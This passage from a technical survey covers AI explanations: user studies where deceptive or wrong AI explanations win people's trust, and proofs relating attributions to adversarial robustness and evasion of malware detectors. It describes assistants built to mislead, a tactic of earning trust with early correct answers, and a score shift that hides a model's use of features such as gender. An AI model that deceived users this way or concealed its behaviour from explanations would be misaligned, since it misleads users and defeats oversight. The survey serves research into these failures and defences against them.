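Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the explanation cannot detect that an answer is wrong. This group's average trust ratings, 4.53 and 4.59, did not differ significantly (p = 0.253). That alone does not prove they were equal, but the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so any average difference in this group is probably less than a fifth of a point. Across all ratings, however, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than correct ones, so they did notice some errors.

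A bigger problem is that participants chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised an error would tend to choose "own knowledge", so the explanation row would mostly contain answers that people could not check. They might have given those answers similar ratings whatever the explanation said. The experiment also had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added.

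Ratings by the same person are not independent either, because some people give high ratings to everything. Fan and colleagues accounted for this in the comparison above, but not when they tested the effect of wrong answers within groups such as age bands. Their result for people aged 65 or older has a p-value of 0.0003, but it is weak evidence about older people in general because the 190 ratings came from five people.

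The study also measured only reported trust, not reliance. Participants did not have to act on an answer. The researchers interpret the trust rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but the sample screen asked how much people trusted the explanation.

Vulnerability varied greatly with the question. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on the hardest questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73 against 4.53). They also trusted wrong answers more in health and business, and much less in mathematics, history and law. An overall gap near zero could therefore result from large gaps in opposite directions. Participants under 25 and those without a degree distinguished less between right and wrong answers, though the problem with the group comparisons applies here too. Wrong explanations won the most trust when they read like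 ordinary expert writing, so readers cannot rely on a manipulative tone to identify them.

### Experiments that measured changed minds and decisions

Other experiments included a comparison that Fan and colleagues lacked, between AI advice with and without an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then revise their rating after seeing an AI's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. For headlines, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false ones by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The researchers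 assigned people to the two groups at random, so this is good evidence that the explanations themselves misled people.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Deceptive explanations shifted beliefs more than honest ones, but many people may have started out roughly right, which would have left honest explanations less room to change their beliefs. The researchers also did not preregister that comparison.

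In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They asked participants whether each answer was correct and paid them for correct judgements. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
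|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning text did not raise acceptance of wrong answers, and the one-sided argument raised it by less than four points. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

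But people do change their answers for the worse. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose choice differed from the AI's suggestion switched to it 48% of the time when the suggestion was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder version of this test. In its third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with a language model for up to five minutes, while others saw only its recommended answer. The advice on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share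 of students who adopted that wrong answer.

| Form of advice | Told the right answer after each question? | Assistant right on first four | Assistant wrong on first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Answer only | No | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students, and bare answers persuaded 17%. In a conversation the assistant can respond to doubts as well as explain, but the comparison again suggests that giving reasons makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

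### Which remedies researchers have tested

General warnings did not prevent misleading explanations from winning trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani told their law students that the summaries showed correlations, not causes, and Jones and colleagues told participants to think critically because the advisor might be wrong. Neither study had a group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

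Feedback had a clearer effect, as only students who learned the right answer after each question came to rely less on an assistant that was always wrong. But feedback also made an assistant with a good record more dangerous. When students had seen proof of its earlier successes, 67% gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% when they had not. An attacker could exploit this by having the assistant give correct answers at first. Students were also poor at recognising intent. In the first experiment, those whose assistant had been wrong on all of the first four questions thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

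More specific information can help too. When Goyal and colleagues told people that the loan model was biased and which universities indicated gender, people recognised the unfairness more often and predicted successful loans for more of the disadvantaged group. This only works if someone knows about the bias and is willing to disclose it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness slightly improved simulated parole decisions but did not significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the AI.

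Readers could also question the model themselves. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore different summaries of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown arguments for and against an answer. Both ideas are promising, but the samples are too small to establish that either works. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the explanations' conclusions did not follow from their reasons. This suggests that training in logic might help, although they did not test any training. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were no better protected against deceptive explanations.

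Fan and colleagues propose, but have not tested, software that checks the citations and figures in an explanation and labels any it cannot verify. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people skip checking an explanation when it takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. Automatic labels might therefore help, because checking would take less effort. But the textbook cited for the wrong answer about the epiglottis exists, so the software would have to check whether the book supports the claim.

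## What theory proves about explanations and a model's robustness

The experiments above tested what people learn from explanations. Proofs can address the more basic question of how much an explanation reveals about a model's robustness, even to a reader who never misreads it. For a linear model, the score and the gradient together give the exact distance an attacker must move an input to change the prediction. For neural networks, this relationship holds only under extra conditions, and some popular attributions can be unrelated to that distance.

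### The distance to the boundary of a linear model

Take a classifier with the score $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, which picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary. An attacker who adds a perturbation $e$ to the input changes the score by $\sum_i w_i e_i$. For a perturbation of a given length, the score falls fastest when $e$ points directly against the weights, and it then falls by $\|w\|\,\|e\|$. The attacker reaches the boundary when that product equals the size of the score. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so the distance is

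$$\rho(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

With weights (3, 4), no constant term and the input (2, 1), the score is 10 and the gradient has length 5, so the attacker must move the input by 2.

The score alone is not enough to determine robustness, since multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score from 10 to 100 but doesn't move the boundary. The gradient alone is not enough either, because in a linear model it is the same for every input.

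The distance also depends on the threat model, because attackers may face different limits:

| What the attacker must keep small | Distance to the boundary | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation | $\lvert f(x)\rvert / \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ | 2 |
| Largest change to any one feature | $\lvert f(x)\rvert / \sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | 1.43 |
| Sum of the changes to all features | $\lvert f(x)\rvert / \max_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | 2.5 |

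The last row gives some support to Melis and colleagues' idea that a detector is harder to evade if it spreads importance evenly across features. Suppose two detectors give an app the same score and their weights have the same total size. The largest weight is smaller in the detector with more even weights, so the attacker needs a larger total change to evade it. But if the attacker can alter every feature a little, evenness makes no difference, because only the total size of the weights matters.

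### Gradients that resemble the input

Researchers had noticed that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples tend to have gradients that look like the input image, while the gradients of ordinary classifiers look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, used the linear formula to explain why. They define the alignment between an input and the gradient as

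$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the two. If a linear score has no constant term, then $f(x) = \langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle$, and the alignment is exactly the distance to the boundary. Among inputs of the same length, the one that points most nearly along the gradient, or directly against it, is the hardest to attack.

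Even a constant term breaks the equality. If $b$ is −5 in the example above, the score drops to 5 and the distance to 1, so an attacker needs a change only half as large, but the gradient, the alignment and the heatmap stay the same. Recoding pixel brightness from [0, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] also breaks the equality, because it changes the alignment without changing any decision, provided the developer adjusts the constant to match.

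A network with many classes has one score per class, and the attacker only needs some rival class $j$ to overtake the predicted class $i$. If all the scores are linear from the input to the boundary, the distance is

$$\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

Many networks consist of linear layers and ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, meaning that they are linear within each of many regions of the input space. The region around an input usually ends before the decision boundary, so the formula gives only an estimate, which Etmann and colleagues call the linearised robustness $\tilde\rho$. In their tests, this estimate closely tracked the distances that a strong attack found, even on photographs. The argument is weak where it goes from this estimate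 to the alignment.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the winning score and $g^\dagger$ the gradient of its lead over the nearest rival. Let $\beta^\dagger$ be the part of that lead that comes from the network's constant terms. Etmann and colleagues prove an upper bound on $\tilde\rho$, and the same triangle inequality also gives a lower bound. Together they give

$$|\tilde\rho(x) - \alpha(x)| \;\le\; \|x\| \left\| \frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

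The first term on the right is large when the features a heatmap usually shows, which raise the winning score, differ from the features an attacker needs, which separate that score from its rival. The second term is the constant from the linear example. When both terms are small, alignment is a good estimate of linearised robustness, but no theorem guarantees that they are small in a trained network.

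In practice, the link held better across models than across inputs to a single model. Among the models that Etmann and colleagues trained, median alignment rose with median robustness, although it levelled off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Within one model, alignment and linearised robustness correlated well on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet's photographs. They attribute the difference to how far each network departs from a linear model.

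### Sufficient features and flipping features

Explanations based on logic keep an exact link to robustness for any classifier, linear or not. A sufficient set is a set of features that guarantees the output as long as they keep their current values, whatever the other features do. A flipping set is a set of features that an attacker can use to change the output while leaving all the others alone. Both must be minimal, which means that no smaller set inside them would do. (The technical names are abductive and contrastive explanations.)

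The function "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)", where each feature is 0 or 1, outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). Holding features 1 and 2 at their values guarantees that output, and so does holding 1 and 3. The sufficient sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}. An attacker can flip the output by changing feature 1 alone, or by changing 2 and 3 together, so the flipping sets are {1} and {2, 3}.

Every sufficient set overlaps every flipping set. If some pair had no feature in common, the attacker could change the output by altering only the flipping set, even though leaving the sufficient set untouched guarantees that the output stays the same. The sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every flipping set, and the reverse also holds, so the full list of one kind can be worked out from the full list of the other.

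The size of the smallest flipping set measures the model's robustness, because it is the minimum number of features an attacker must change to flip the output. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that an adversarial example that changes $k$ features exists exactly when a set of $k$ features can flip the output. In the example, {1} is a flipping set, so the attacker needs to change only one feature.

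*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a version of this duality that does not depend on any particular input. In this version, an explanation is a minimal combination of feature values that forces a given output whatever the other values are, such as "$x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$" for the output 1. A counterexample is a minimal combination that forces a different output, here "$x_1 = 0$" or "$x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$". Each explanation must contradict each counterexample on at least one feature, because otherwise some input would match both and the model would have to give it two outputs. To change the output for a specific input, an attacker sets the values in the counterexample closest to it and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020)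 proved the local form, for the sets that belong to one input.

The duality needs the complete list of sets, though, and a user normally sees one explanation. The set {1, 2} is a correct sufficient set at (1, 1, 1) for all of these functions:

| Function | Sufficient sets | Flipping sets | Fewest changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} | 1 |
| $x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$) | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | 1 |
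| At least two of the three | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 2 |
| ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$ | {1, 2}, {3} | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 2 |

A user who sees only {1, 2} cannot tell whether the attacker needs one change or two. Several explanations are more useful, especially if they don't overlap, because the attacker has to change at least one feature in every sufficient set. If two sets share no feature, as in the last row, the attacker must change at least two.

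Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva found an extreme case of this redundancy in a small network that distinguished the digits 5 and 6. To keep the computation feasible, they made every pixel black or white and let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. Any single black pixel in the patch guaranteed the answer "5", so an attacker confined to the patch had to make all 20 pixels white to change that answer.

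Sufficient sets also capture the absence of features, which Drebin's explanations omit because they list only features that the app contains. Suppose a detector flags apps that score above 1.5. An app contains feature 1 (weight 2) and feature 2 (weight 1) but lacks feature 3 (weight −2), so it scores 3. A Drebin-style list names features 1 and 2. The only sufficient set consists of the presence of feature 1 and the absence of feature 3, since adding feature 3 would lower the score to 1. An attacker who can only add features would therefore add feature 3. According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some flipping set exactly when it belongs to some sufficient set, so a defender can ignore features that belong to no sufficient set. Feature 2 is one of these, so it can't help the attacker with a minimal change.

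Counting features makes little sense for images, where an attacker would rather change many pixels slightly. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore require the guarantee to hold only for inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. At (1, 1, 1) with no limit on distance, all three features are needed to guarantee the output. If the changes may add up to at most 1, feature 1 is sufficient, because the other two can't grow enough to break the second condition. The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$, so an explanation of this kind is ambiguous unless $\varepsilon$ is stated. If $\varepsilon$ is so small that no adversarial example exists, the minimal sufficient set of features is empty, and this empty explanation proves robustness at that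 distance.

### The same decisions with different gradients

Gradients lack this exact link, and one reason has to do with how classifiers produce probabilities. Most neural classifiers compute a score $f_i(x)$ for each class and convert the scores with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The gradient of each score, however, changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be almost any function.

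Here is a malware detector with two classes before and after such a shift, with $g(x) = -2x_1 + 5x_3$:

| | Malicious score | Harmless score | Gradient of the malicious score | Lead of "malicious" over "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | (2, 1, 0) | $2x_1 + x_2$ |
| Shifted | $x_2 + 5x_3$ | $-2x_1 + 5x_3$ | (0, 1, 5) | $2x_1 + x_2$ |

The two detectors make identical decisions, so they have the same adversarial examples and the same robustness. Yet the shifted detector's gradient gives no credit to feature 1, which matters most, and the most credit to feature 3, which affects no decision. The owner of a loan model could hide the model's use of gender in the same way.

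*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the shift on VGG19, a standard image network. The test used Grad-CAM to locate a football in a photograph. Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from gradients at a late layer of the network. After the alteration, heatmaps from the raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while heatmaps from the probabilities did not change.

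This particular shift therefore doesn't affect explanations of probabilities or of one class's lead over another. It also doesn't affect the distance formula for several classes, which uses differences between scores, or sufficient sets, which depend only on the decisions. The shift isn't possible in a detector with a single score and a fixed threshold, such as Drebin.

Computed quality scores can fail to detect the problem. The infidelity formula of Yeh and colleagues compares the attribution with changes in the model's output. If that output is the raw malicious score, the gradient (0, 1, 5) predicts every change perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about tests that delete pixels, and recommend measuring the effect on probabilities or accuracy.

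The shift does not change gradients of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, because the loss depends only on probabilities. But adding a fast ripple such as $0.001\sin(1000x_1)$ to the loss can change its gradient by 1, even though it changes the loss by at most 0.001. The same ripple could change the result of Integrated Gradients by at most 0.002, because that method averages gradients along a path. Attackers can also exploit this kind of curvature to manipulate attributions.

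Raw-score gradients often look sensible in ordinary networks, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the scores also encode which images are typical of each class, and the gradients partly reflect this information instead of the decision. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and adjusted the training of some so that they would model the data better. Gradients from those networks identified the unimportant pixels of an ordinary network more accurately than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This fits the hypothesis, and it means a clear heatmap may reflect the data more than the model it comes from.

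### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

The score shift requires someone to alter the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that needs no tampering and covers two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both are complete and linear in the following sense. Let $\mu$ be the baseline, which may be a single input or a whole distribution. An attribution method $\Phi$ is complete if, for every model, baseline and input,

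$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the attribution of each feature depends only on its own function:

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j)$$

These properties sound desirable, but together they fix the attribution in a way that ignores what the model does near the input. In a sum of separate functions, each feature must receive exactly $f_j(x_j)$ minus its average over the baseline. The toy detector from the start showed the consequence, since Integrated Gradients gave the number of text-message calls a credit of 1 although the score was flat at two calls. Other detectors would give the same credit (treating the number of calls as continuous, with a baseline of zero):

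| Contribution of $x_1$ to the score | Attribution at $x_1 = 2$ | Effect of a slight increase in $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, 1)$ | 1 | None |
| $x_1 / 2$ | 1 | Score rises |
| $2x_1$ up to $x_1 = 1$, then $3 - x_1$ | 1 | Score falls |

The theorem generalises this example. A reader wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value $x_j$, and is considering two candidate behaviours, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$. The theorem requires two assumptions.

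Assumption 1 is about the feature and the baseline. There must be numbers $L$ and $R$ such that

$$[x_j - \delta,\, x_j + \delta] \subseteq (L, R) \subseteq \{x'_j : x' \in \mathcal{X}\} \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_j\big((L,R) \setminus [x_j-\delta,\, x_j+\delta]\big) > 0$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs. In words, the feature can take every value in some interval around the neighbourhood, and the baseline puts some weight inside that interval but outside the neighbourhood.

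Assumption 2 requires the model class to be rich enough. For each candidate behaviour $g$, the class must contain every function that satisfies two conditions. Whenever $x'_j$ lies within $\delta$ of $x_j$, the function equals $g(x'_j)$, whatever the other features are. Everywhere else, it is continuous with two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent these functions exactly if $g$ is also piecewise linear.

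Now let the reader use any rule that decides between the two behaviours from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting $g^{(0)}$, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly accepting $g^{(1)}$, each for the least favourable model in the class. Under the two assumptions, every complete and linear method satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

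A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule does better than guessing. The proof constructs a model with any given local behaviour and any given attribution value by changing the function outside the neighbourhood until the attribution equals that value.

Suppose $g^{(0)}$ stays above the detection threshold throughout the neighbourhood, while $g^{(1)}$ dips below it. An attacker who can change the feature by $\delta$ evades the second model but not the first, and the reader cannot reliably tell from the attribution which model they have.

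The theorem excludes linear models, for which these attributions are exact, and it requires continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which would still exclude Drebin's binary features. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. They prove that the gradient always distinguishes a flat score from a steep one in a small enough neighbourhood.

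The theorem considers the worst model in a huge class, which real training might never produce, so the researchers also studied simple random models and trained networks. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they show that the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of all models, for a suitable range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

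Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly instead. Suppose the output changes by at most as much as the input does, and the reader wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 when a feature moves by 0.05. By their formula, a test with $n$ random queries never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability $1 - (1 - 0.4)^n$, which is 92% for five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may move together. For ten features, they estimate that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 queries.

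### Explanations with a proof of sufficiency

Random queries can miss a rare failure, so a defender who needs a guarantee must use a verifier, a program that takes a network, an input and a set of features the attacker may change within a limit $\varepsilon$. It either proves that the class cannot change or returns an altered input with a different class. Huang and Marques-Silva show how to use any such verifier to find sufficient sets. Their procedure starts with all features fixed and releases them one at a time. If the verifier finds an altered input that changes the class, the procedure fixes the feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

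For "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)" at (1, 1, 1), releasing feature 1 lets the output flip, so feature 1 stays fixed. Feature 2 can be released safely, but releasing feature 3 as well would let the output flip, so the procedure returns {1, 3}. Starting with feature 3 would have produced {1, 2}. The procedure needs only one query per feature, but each query can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

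In practice, a verifier therefore has a time limit, so a query may end without an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could compute minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, the standard approach treats a timeout as a failure and keeps the feature in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain features that don't matter.

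Their new approach puts features with a timeout into a separate group, the unknowns, and lets these vary too when it tests the next feature. With more freedom, the verifier finds class-changing inputs much more often. They tested both approaches on networks whose training had already made them robust and easier to verify, with a limit of 60 seconds per query:

| Network and images | Approach | Features listed | Of these, with a class-changing input | Time per image |
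|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs, small photographs | Standard | 461 | 0 | 2.5 hours |
| | New | 462 | 210 | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 ReLUs, digits | Standard | 452 | 0 | 4 hours |
| | New | 457 | 207 | 1.2 hours |
| 230,000 ReLUs, small photographs | Standard | 731 | 0 | 7.1 hours |
| | New | 733 | 467 | 1.8 hours |

The figures for the largest network are averages over only three images per dataset. Under the standard approach, the digit explanations contained an average of 452 of the image's 784 pixels, and every one of those pixels was included because the verifier ran out of time. The explanations therefore record timeouts rather than show which pixels the network relies on.

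The new approach is more informative, but its labels need careful interpretation. A feature counts as decisive if the verifier finds a class-changing input when that feature, the unknowns and the features already cleared may all vary. The verifier has not determined whether varying the unknowns could have changed the class while that feature stayed fixed. De Palma and colleagues do prove that if all the listed features stay fixed, no change to the others within $\varepsilon$ alters the class.

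That guarantee is much stronger than anything an attribution offers, but it is narrow. For the digits, $\varepsilon$ was 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A backdoor trigger that is a white square on a black background changes pixels by 1, so the proof does not rule it out even when the square covers only free pixels. Each proof also applies to only one image.

Other researchers have made the queries easier or fewer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) makes them easier by starting from a simplified version of the network and refining it where necessary. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) restricts the model to a sum of small networks that each take one feature, similar to Drebin but with curves in place of weights. A verifier can examine each small network separately, which takes far less computation, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number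 of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to sums in which small groups of features interact; the number of queries then grows linearly.

All of these methods depend on verifiers that, as of November 2026, don't scale to state-of-the-art networks. Faster verifiers would help, but it would still be hard to find the smallest sufficient set, as opposed to one from which no feature can be dropped. That problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general networks, and computer scientists believe the class $\Sigma_2^P$ is harder than NP. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard even for additive models with small groups of interacting features.

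## Do explanations track measured robustness across inputs and models?

Verifiers are too slow for large networks, so a quickly computed indicator of robustness would be useful even without a proof. Melis and colleagues tested one candidate, evenness, on Android malware detectors. Evenness measures how equally an attribution spreads importance over the features. Apps with more even explanations were mostly harder to disguise, but simpler facts about an app may account for part of this result. In image classifiers trained to resist attacks, the relationship is often reversed.

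### Why reliance on a few features makes evasion easier

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, recall that Lowd and Meek showed more than twenty years ago how to fool spam filters by adding a few "good words" common in legitimate email. A linear malware detector has the same weakness. Suppose an app scores 5 points above the threshold. If it lacks two features with weights of −2.5, adding both evades the detector. If no weight is below −0.25, the attacker must add at least 20 features.

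*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applied this idea in a detector called Sec-SVM, which limits the size of every weight during training. This limits the influence of any single feature, so the detector has to rely on many. Its designers report that this made evasion require about ten times as many changes to the app.

A defender can see from a linear detector's weights how evenly it relies on its features. Melis and colleagues used attributions to measure this evenness in nonlinear detectors too.

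### How the study measured robustness and evenness

The robustness measure comes from attacks. Let $\ell_i(\varepsilon)$ be the detector's loss on malicious app $i$ after the attacker has added $\varepsilon$ features. The loss is near zero if the detector still confidently flags the app, and large if it confidently lets the app through. Melis and colleagues turn each loss into a number between 0 and 1, then average over the apps and the attack sizes:

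$$\mathcal{R} = \operatorname{mean}_{\varepsilon,\,i}\; \exp\big(-\ell_i(\varepsilon)\big)$$

They call $\mathcal{R}$ the adversarial robustness metric. If attacks of three sizes leave a single app with losses of 0, 1 and 2, the three terms are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and the app's robustness is their average, 0.50. The loss depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the decisions, so the metric is better suited to comparing apps under one detector than to comparing detectors.

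To measure evenness, ignore the signs of the $m$ attributions and sort their sizes from largest to smallest, $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_m$. Let $F_k$ be the share of the total that belongs to the top $k$:

$$F_k = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_k}{a_1 + \dots + a_m}$$

The two evenness measures are

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\big(m - F_1 - F_2 - \dots - F_m\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_m}{m\,a_1}$$

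The first measure depends on the whole distribution. The second, which comes from *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), compares the total with the single largest attribution. For four features:

| Attribution | $F_k$ for $k$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 | $\mathcal{E}_1$ | $\mathcal{E}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (7, 1, 1, 1) | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

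Both measures ignore signs, so evidence that an app is harmless counts the same as evidence that it is malicious. Both also depend on $m$. Appending four zeros to (1, 1, 1, 1) lowers the first measure from 1 to 0.43 and the second to 0.5.

### Results for five detectors

Melis and colleagues used two sets of real apps. The Drebin set had 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract set had 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They repeated the experiment five times, each time training on 60,000 randomly chosen apps and testing on the rest.

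Four of the five detectors were linear: Drebin's original support vector machine (SVM), Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression. The fifth was a nonlinear SVM that judges an app by its similarity to apps from the training data. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector but could only add features. The researchers computed attributions with Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients for 1,000 malicious apps from each set, and correlated evenness with robustness separately for each detector:

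| Detector and attribution method | Drebin, $\mathcal{E}_1$ | Drebin, $\mathcal{E}_2$ | Tesseract, $\mathcal{E}_1$ | Tesseract, $\mathcal{E}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Gradient×Input | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Linear SVM, Gradient×Input | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression, Gradient×Input | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Sec-SVM, Gradient×Input | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
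| Nonlinear SVM, Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Nonlinear SVM, Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Nonlinear SVM, Gradient | 0.04 | 0.68 | −0.78 | −0.58 |

Based on Pearson correlations, the first evenness measure accounts for about 64% of the variation in robustness on Drebin under the nonlinear SVM when the attributions come from Gradient×Input, and for about 22% under ridge regression. On Tesseract, the figure for ridge regression is only 3%.

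The paper's text describes the Tesseract results for Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients as significant at p < 0.01 in all cases, but its table reports only p < 0.1 for most ridge regression entries. Even that may overstate their significance, because most of the reported p-values fit a sample of about 100 apps, the number shown in the plots, rather than 1,000. With 100 apps, a correlation of 0.18 has a p-value of about 0.07, and a correlation of 0.10 has one of about 0.32.

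The three attribution methods can be compared only on the nonlinear SVM. For the four linear detectors, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients are identical, and the plain gradient is the same for every app, so its evenness cannot correlate with anything. On the nonlinear SVM, the plain gradient did badly because its correlation with robustness changed sign between datasets. A defender could use a strong negative correlation if they knew about it in advance, but one who had calibrated the method on Drebin with the second measure would have expected a correlation of +0.68 and found −0.58 on Tesseract. They would have mistaken the apps that were easiest to disguise for the hardest.

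### What else could explain the correlation across apps

The paper gives four worked examples, pairing each of two malware apps with each of two detectors. One app is from the FakeInstaller family and the other is from the Plankton family. The attributions are computed with Gradient×Input. The last column of the table below is recalculated from the published attributions with $m$ = 1,000.

| App | Detector | $\mathcal{E}_1$ | $\mathcal{E}_2$ | Additions needed to evade | $\mathcal{E}_2$ with $m$ = 1,000 |
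|---|---|---|---|---|---|
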